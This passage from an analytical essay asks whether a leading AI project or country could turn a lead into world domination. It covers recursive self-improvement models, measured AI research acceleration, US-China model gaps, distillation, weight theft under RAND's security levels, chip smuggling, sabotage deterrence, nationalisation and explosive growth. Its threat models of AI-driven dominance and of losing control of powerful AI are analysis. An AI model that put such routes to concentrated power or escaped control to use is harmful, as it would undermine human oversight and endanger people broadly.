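For cases in between, let s be the share of progress that each project makes for itself. Once the leader crosses the threshold, public research speeds up tenfold for everyone, but the follower's own research does not speed up until the follower crosses too. The follower therefore moves at 10(1 − s) + s units a year, and its delay is 0.5 divided by that speed.

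| Share of progress made in-house | Time lead after the speed-up | Capability gap, in years of work at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 6 months | 5.0 |
| 90 per cent | 96 days | 2.6 |
| 50 per cent | 33 days | 0.9 |
| 30 per cent | 25 days | 0.7 |
| 10 per cent | 20 days | 0.55 |
| Almost none | 18 days | 0.5 |

Even a project that makes 90 per cent of its own progress loses almost half of its time lead. If it makes only 30 per cent, which Kokotajlo thought would probably be enough, it ends up 25 days ahead, with a gap not much wider than before. The leader would need a larger starting lead or some further advantage to get from there to world domination.

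The example assumes that public research speeds up as soon as the leader does. If researchers who publish their work don't have the leader's tools, public research will speed up later and the leader will gain more than in the example. But ideas may become harder to find, which would slow the leader first.

A leader whose time lead has shrunk from six months to 18 days is no further ahead in capability than before, but it has far less time to use its advantage. That matters because tasks such as building thousands of missile interceptors would not necessarily speed up along with the research.

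### The software intelligence explosion

Some researchers expect something like the entirely in-house case if AI takes over AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which improve the software further. The whole process could happen inside one company. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean that an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company regards this as neither achieved nor inevitable.

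Whether such a process speeds up or slows down depends partly on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to its software's efficiency.

If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, but twice as much AI labour is available, so every doubling takes the same time. More generally, each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if r is 2, because each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, but it slows down if r is 0.5, because each takes twice as long, even though no human is holding it back. So r = 1 is a threshold like the one in Yudkowsky's chain-reaction comparison.

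With r at 2 and a first doubling in six months, the formula implies an unlimited number of doublings within about 20 months. Some other limit would stop the process first. One candidate is computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If the supply of chips is fixed, progress then rises with the square root of labour, so a hundred times as much labour yields ten times the progress. Under that assumption, the loop accelerates only if r is greater than 2. With r at exactly 2, as in the example above, each doubling would take as long as the last.

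A stricter bottleneck would limit progress sooner. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI speeds up only the coding, they could get at most twice as much done even if code became instant, as a reader pointed out in response to Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), as agents take over more tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate fill more of its researchers' time and limit progress more. OpenAI also expects that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

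Suppose the limits are loose, r is 2, and two projects go through the same explosion six months apart. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as efficient as the follower's. A year later it is nearly 12 times as efficient, although the time lead is still six months. If the leader then reaches a limit on what software can do with its chips, the follower reaches the same limit six months later. The gap then closes, unless the leader has used those six months to obtain more chips or to stop the follower.

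This sequence happens only if the leader alone has automated research until the follower builds its own system. If the leader sells access to its AI, or if several companies automate their research at about the same time, the leader and its rivals speed up together, and a six-month lead can shrink to weeks.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence comes from inside two companies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

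By that measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gains may be smaller in research where success is harder to judge.

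Doubling the overall rate takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra works through the steps:

- AI capability grows through better software and through more computing power for training. If software had supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress, software progress would have to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
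- If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or between 4 and 9.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Her rough estimate for the present is 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report an approximately twelvefold speed-up from internal models. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people. These figures also show that diminishing returns and limits on experiments are already having an effect. Doubling the rate of progress may take roughly ten times the labour.

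OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, instead tracks how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed the kinds of tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise.

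*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the more complex coding tasks for running finished models. Researchers still use them heavily. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August, and each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team to keep three months' access to the best agents.

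People still supply most of the judgement. In the September report, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. When staff sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to humans. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights about the first stage of training for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

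### Forecasts for 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts because of METR's findings. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Each forecaster also gives a chance between 35 and 65 per cent that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

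They estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which is about 1 plus 80 per cent of METR's extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model. They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | What it projects forward | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
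| Research taste | Recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point of capability | How much more each gain on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
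| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software feedback loop that is assumed to accelerate | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Several rely on measurements from Anthropic, and METR's assessment was the largest influence on the forecasters. The earliest date is also sensitive to recent history. It moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to show an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May, because simulated histories that fit both figures tend to speed up more slowly.

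### One fast project or several

METR's finding covers only Anthropic, so it shows how fast the company is moving but provides little evidence about its lead. If every leading project has doubled its pace, a gap that used to take six months to close now takes three. If only Anthropic has doubled its pace, each year it gains on every rival by the amount of progress that used to take a year. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to a factor of 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic may therefore be pulling ahead, but a combined figure can't show how fast any particular rival is improving.

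Given OpenAI's figures, Anthropic is probably not the only company that has automated a large part of its research. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude produced some of the ratings. OpenAI counts successes on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Both measures rose over the same months, but they don't establish which company is ahead.

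An earlier acceleration appeared across the whole field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with several companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. This looks like Kokotajlo's wind, because a new approach sped up many projects and the leader did not keep the benefit to itself.

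Private access to better models, by contrast, can widen a lead. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training AI. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests that a company could work considerably faster than its rivals by using its best model for several months before releasing it. Zach Mink of The Rundown AI adds that early access gives a company time to learn how to use a new model, and that a large budget lets it run many copies.

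Outsiders may not see such a lead developing. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The sustained acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". At least one leading company therefore believes it has ideas worth keeping secret. Secrecy gains Anthropic very little if its rivals have already found the same ideas. Otherwise, its lead may hold up better than one based mostly on public research, for as long as the ideas stay secret.

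## How rivals copy, catch up with or stop a leader

A leader's secrets protect it only while rivals cannot discover, buy or steal the same knowledge. In 2026, most of the leads that outsiders could measure were shorter than a year, and the gaps between the top three companies were much shorter than that.

### The leads of 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62, according to Qi Ruifeng's article for the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). In spring, OpenAI had led on a different index, from Epoch AI. Among models on general release by the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. OpenAI had taken eight and a half months to gain 8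 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so at that pace its three-point lead amounted to about three months. This estimate is uncertain because the margin of error on each score spans 10 to 12 points.

The gap to Chinese and open-weight models is wider. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough chips can run it. The best of these models are Chinese. Estimates of the gap vary:

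- Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best US models by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. The gap has been as small as four months and as large as 14.
- Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on the same index.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier.
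- On cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models level with closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes both figures.
- Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best US and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

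The measured gap between open-weight models and the leading model depends partly on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It treats the two as level if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled results, which gives an average gap of four months. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average gap grows to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November, so Kimi was at least five months behind by score alone, but the two models' margins of error overlap heavily.

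How far DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to trail GPT-5.5 depends on the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, it came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 per cent to GPT-5.5's 79, and on a private programming test it scored 44 to GPT-5.5's 78. DeepSeek's own selection of tests implied a lag of about two months, whereas CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results.

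CAISI combines the tests with a statistical model that psychologists use for exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). On the scale CAISI reports, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. Stanford's 2.7 per cent is harder to interpret, because two models that both do well on easy tests can differ greatly on hard ones.

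Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, came out in July and got very different results from different testers. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at building web pages and other visible parts of software. On the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, it outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), a joint British and American test, found it well below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks.

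By December no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The highest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points. Qi points out that it had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis added more software engineering, scientific work and private questions to its tests in late October. He thinks the new tests are better because they measure whether a model can do long, difficult jobs by itself. The lower rank is therefore weak evidence that the US lead has grown, and somewhat better evidence that the older tests understated that lead.

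Kokotajlo's range for a decisive lead is 0.3 to 3 years. Most of the measured gaps between countries are near the bottom of that range, so they would be decisive only in his fastest scenarios. The gaps between the top three US companies are generally even smaller.

### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, while its public flagship was less capable.

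The real gap between two projects equals the public gap plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower does. Suppose a leading US company holds its finished model back for four months, a Chinese follower holds its own back for one, and the public gap is seven months. The real gap is then ten months. If the follower holds its model back longer than the leader does, the real gap is smaller than the public one.

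Open-weight models make this easier to misjudge. They tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public tests. Chinese companies also seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, so the best open-weight model may no longer be China's best. And a secret government project in either country would not appear on any index.

### Ideas and people

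Followers learn from what leaders publish, and sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without fully explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published its method, which other companies could then use.

American and Chinese companies borrow from each other. mtslive credits Chinese companies in *America First* with several techniques that have become central to American models. Hsiao (2026) says in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models. A company that publishes its work to catch up with the leader may therefore help the leader too.

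Researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. A new recruit is not allowed to take code or documents, but can still remember which experiments failed. This knowledge loses value faster as research speeds up. If research moves twice as fast, six-month-old knowledge is as out of date as year-old knowledge used to be.

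### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower sends the leader's model many tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This usually costs much less than working out by trial and error how to get good answers. AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The technique itself is legal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

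On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Anthropic has said that Chinese laboratories opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

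*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards this practice, known as distillation, as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

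The documents are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but they don't show how much of China's progress it explains. To find out, someone would have to train similar models with and without the American outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks as some support for a US official's claim that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. A distilled model would be weak where the original refused to answer. But a company that had concentrated on ordinary programming might produce a model with the same weakness. mtslive thinks American models contributed something to Kimi K3, but doubts that this explains all its abilities.

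Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can help a follower catch up with the leader but doesn't help it much to overtake. The follower has to wait until the leader gives customers access to a model, and by the time it has collected outputs and trained on them, the leader may have a better one. A leader could cut off the supply of outputs by no longer selling its best models, but it would also give up the revenue from them.

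Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about two and a half days.

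If a rival steals the leader's best model and can run it, the two are briefly level. The leader still has its staff, its research notes and usually more chips, so it can move ahead again unless the rival keeps stealing. But if the model can do AI research, the rival has also gained a research workforce, and it could then keep up with the leader just as a software intelligence explosion begins.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation defined five levels of security, each based on which attackers a company could probably stop.

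| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | About ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
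| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional leading company starts at about level 2 and is working towards level 3. A month later Anthropic introduced stronger protections against theft, but did not promise in its policy to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This evidence is old for such a fast-moving industry, but even a company that has since reached level 3 would probably lose its weights to a major intelligence service that made stealing them a priority.

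Reaching Level 5 would require changes that slow a company down, such as isolating the computers that hold the weights and tightly limiting who can use them. RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to do it. If a careful company spends months on these changes, its lead shrinks, but what remains is better protected.

### Chips

A follower can also try to catch up by spending money on computing power. In the United States, a company with enough money can rent it from a cloud provider or order its own chips. The main obstacle for Chinese companies is US export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

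Anthropic describes two common ways around these rules: smuggling chips and renting them abroad. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Renting is possible because the rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

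China's chipmakers can replace only a small part of what these rules block. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. According to another, tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

Cotra's model treats research labour and experiments as equally important. If both countries have equally many human researchers of equal skill, the one with 11 times the chips progresses about 3.3 times as fast, the square root of 11. If AI does the research and runs on the same chips, labour also rises elevenfold, and so does the rate of progress. Export controls could therefore become more powerful as companies automate research, though these figures leave out copying and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

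So far, far higher spending has bought a lead of only months. In one recent year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. US private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to Stanford. Companies with fewer chips have made up much of the difference by using them more efficiently and by copying.

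### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States could turn this advantage into a much longer lead. It describes the lead at the time as "at least several months" and sets a goal of 12 to 24 months for 2028.

It describes two futures. In one, the US government stops chip smuggling, closes foreign data centres to Chinese companies, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and punishes distillation. American models are then one to two years ahead, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that US companies release in 2028. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China might even gain the advantage in practice by adopting slightly weaker models faster across its economy and armed forces.

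The main argument is that computing power compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better AI helps to build its successors. Anthropic also thinks American companies have far more revenue and investment to pay for chips. It acknowledges that Chinese companies have talented staff, plenty of data and cheap energy, but thinks these are not enough without the chips.

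A lead of a year or more is plausible, because the largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 was 14 months. Whether better enforcement could produce one depends on why Chinese companies have stayed so close. Closing the loopholes could set them back a long way if they rely mostly on smuggled chips and the outputs of American models, but it would achieve less if they rely mostly on good engineering and published research. Anthropic favours the first explanation. It also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

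ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven of the essay's assumptions, starting with its deadline. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The new essay moved the critical date to 2028, and ChinAI objects to treating the next two years as the only period that matters. This is a fair warning about forecasts whose dates keep moving later, but evidence since May of faster AI research has made an early date more plausible.

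In September Amodei took a different line in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The speed of AI progress since about the summer had worried him. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei never explains how a small advantage in frontier models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics and lead to military domination. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

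How long a rival takes to catch up also depends partly on the leader's own pace. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese progress into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models. If the leader slows down, some of the progress that comes from the United States slows too.

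Suppose two countries normally progress at the same speed, with the follower seven months behind, and the leader then halves its speed. If the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader, it keeps its old speed and catches up in 14 months. If 40 per cent of its progress comes from distilling the leader's models and that part also halves, the follower moves at 80 per cent of its old speed and needs about 23 months. If the leader stops distillation before slowing down, the follower loses that 40 per cent altogether and needs almost six years. The percentages are invented, but stopping distillation first would clearly give the leader more time than the 14 months in the first calculation.

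### Sabotage and the threat of war

A state that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power would stand by while a rival sought AI dominance. A threatened state would have reason to sabotage the project whether it expected the rival to succeed or to lose control of its AI.

The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on the project. It could then use hackers or insiders to quietly spoil training runs, move on to attacking the data centres' power and cooling, and finally bomb the buildings. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already do much of this, so the threat should discourage anyone from racing for dominance. They recommend that governments agree in advance on how such a conflict could escalate,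 and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Deterring a bid for dominance through AI differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no single event marks the point at which AI research becomes a bid for dominance. An intelligence explosion in software could also begin inside existing data centres, without visible construction. Outsiders might learn about it only after the leader had a model that could defend its networks against them.

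Sabotage might not achieve much either. A company can keep copies of its weights in many places and move its work to other data centres. Bombing one site might gain the attacker a few months and convince the leader's government to protect the rest. Sabotage is more useful early, when a project depends on a few sites, but the attacker then has less reason to believe it faces a mortal threat.

The threat is believable only if the attacker fears losing enough to carry it out. Suppose domination by a rival and nuclear war would be equally bad, and a strike would halve the rival's chance of domination but carry a 15 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the attacker thinks the rival has a 20 per cent chance of domination, striking lowers that to 10 per cent but adds the 15 per cent risk of war, for a total of 25, so waiting is better. If the attacker puts the chance at 40 per cent, the total after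 a strike is 35, so striking is better. The threshold is 30 per cent. A government that doubts premise 2 therefore has little reason to attack, while one that firmly believes the premise may attack even if the premise is false.

Governments are likely to misjudge each other's strength because AI is much harder to measure than missiles or aircraft. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two states could each expect to win a war, perhaps because one had secretly compromised the other's computers. Some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived, in which case a war to prevent domination would be unnecessary. Even then, fear of a first strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis. *Against Racing to AGI* describes preventive war as especially plausible if the leader cannot convincingly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Even a careful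 project would struggle to make that promise convincing, because foreign governments have no reliable way to check its intentions.

Deterrence could still slow a leader without stopping it. A company that expects sabotage has to check its training data, vet its staff and spread its computers over more sites. Its government might also accept inspections to reassure rivals. The leader would probably stay ahead, but with less freedom to use its lead.

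### Control by a home government

A leader's own government has simpler ways to intervene. It can refuse permits, buy a controlling share, make contracts conditional on access, restrict what the company sells, or take over the project. Bostrom expects that a government would nationalise a project close to takeoff, but this depends on officials noticing in time. Officials in Washington now have plenty of warning. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

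The US government ran the country's railways from the end of 1917 until 1920, and in 1946 Congress put nuclear materials and the plants that made them under a government commission. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over an AI company against its will might therefore need new legislation, which could take longer to pass than the company's lead lasted.

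A government takeover could end a company's lead but lengthen its country's. Officials could combine the chips and researchers of several companies, stop the sale of the best models, and bring in intelligence agencies to protect the weights. Merging three companies with equal computing power would give the new project three times as much as any of them had before. But the merger would also remove competitors that had been finding different solutions, and it might convince foreign governments that the country had begun a bid for dominance.

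A careful company could build the system first and then lose control of it to government officials. Those officials would decide how much speed to give up for safety, and they might have entered the race for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

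## Whether a lead in AI can become economic dominance

A leader in AI might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing so fast that it ends up producing nearly everything. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

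### Growth that speeds itself up

In recent history economies have doubled roughly every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both keep growing at the same rate it will stay eight times as large.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this once robots can do physical work too. A country today can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots did the work, output would go into building more of them, they would produce more output, and the growth rate would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

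His equation for this kind of growth is Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years and k is the strength of the feedback. At any moment the growth rate is k times the size of the economy, so larger economies grow faster. If k is 0.001, an economy of 60 starts growing at 6 per cent a year and an economy of 40 at 4 per cent. After 15 years the larger economy has reached 60/(1 − 0.9), or 600, and the smaller 40/(1 − 0.6), or 100. The leader's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. Less than two years later the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe the period before growth runs into some limit.

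The smaller economy takes about eight years and four months to grow from 40 to 60. From then on it follows the leader's path with a fixed delay, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. In a footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson imagines a leader 50 per cent larger than its follower, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's 3 per cent growth. If economies came to double every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large.

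Suppose two economies were on the same growth path but seven months apart, which is the average gap between the best Chinese and American AI models.

| Growth | Leader's share of the two economies' output |
|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 50.4 per cent |
| 5 per cent a year | 50.7 per cent |
| Doubling every year | 60 per cent |
| Doubling every three months | 83 per cent |
| Doubling every month | 99 per cent |

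A lead of this length matters little economically at ordinary growth rates, but it would be overwhelming if output doubled every month. Davidson thinks the number of factories and machines might eventually double within weeks.

Many economists do not expect AI to cause explosive growth soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable guess, even though they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. If the United States alone grew at 5 per cent a year for 15 years while the rest of the world grew at 2 per cent, its share of world output would rise from about 25 to 34 per cent.

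People who expect much faster growth often point to the Industrial Revolution, when annual growth in British output per person rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07 to 1.02 per cent. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, replies that individual years of growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common before the Industrial Revolution and are much rarer now. An acceleration today that was similar in size relative to normal year-to-year variation would bring growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8 per cent. This weakens the historical argument for explosive growth, but it has less bearing on Davidson's mechanism, because the machines of the Industrial Revolution still needed people to run them.

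### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade share in one another's growth, so the equation should apply to a whole trading bloc. Suppose the United States, with 25 per cent of world output, stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with one another. With k at 0.001, its economy would grow from 25 to 33 in ten years, and the rest of the world's would grow from 75 to 300. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

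He thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of the total. The comparison is generous to his argument, since Britain's rise took 400 years and never brought it close to producing half of the world's output.

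By Davidson's rough figures, the United States and its allies (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already produce 50.5 per cent of world output, so they would lose their majority if Australia alone left.

Even a leader with a majority would grow more slowly if it cut off trade. Its share of total output would rise, but the total would be smaller. In the earlier example, the economies of 60 and 40 would form a single economy of 100 if they traded freely. If each kept its share, the larger would reach 600 after nine years, compared with 15 years if it cut off trade.

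No country makes everything it needs, either. To produce advanced chips without foreign help, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

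This answer assumes that everyone loses equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 and everyone else's fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority.

### Copying

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A leader has to discover new technology, but followers can copy it, as Japan and China did when they caught up with richer countries in the 20th century. Followers in AI can train models on the outputs of the leader's AI, and buy the leader's robots and take them apart.

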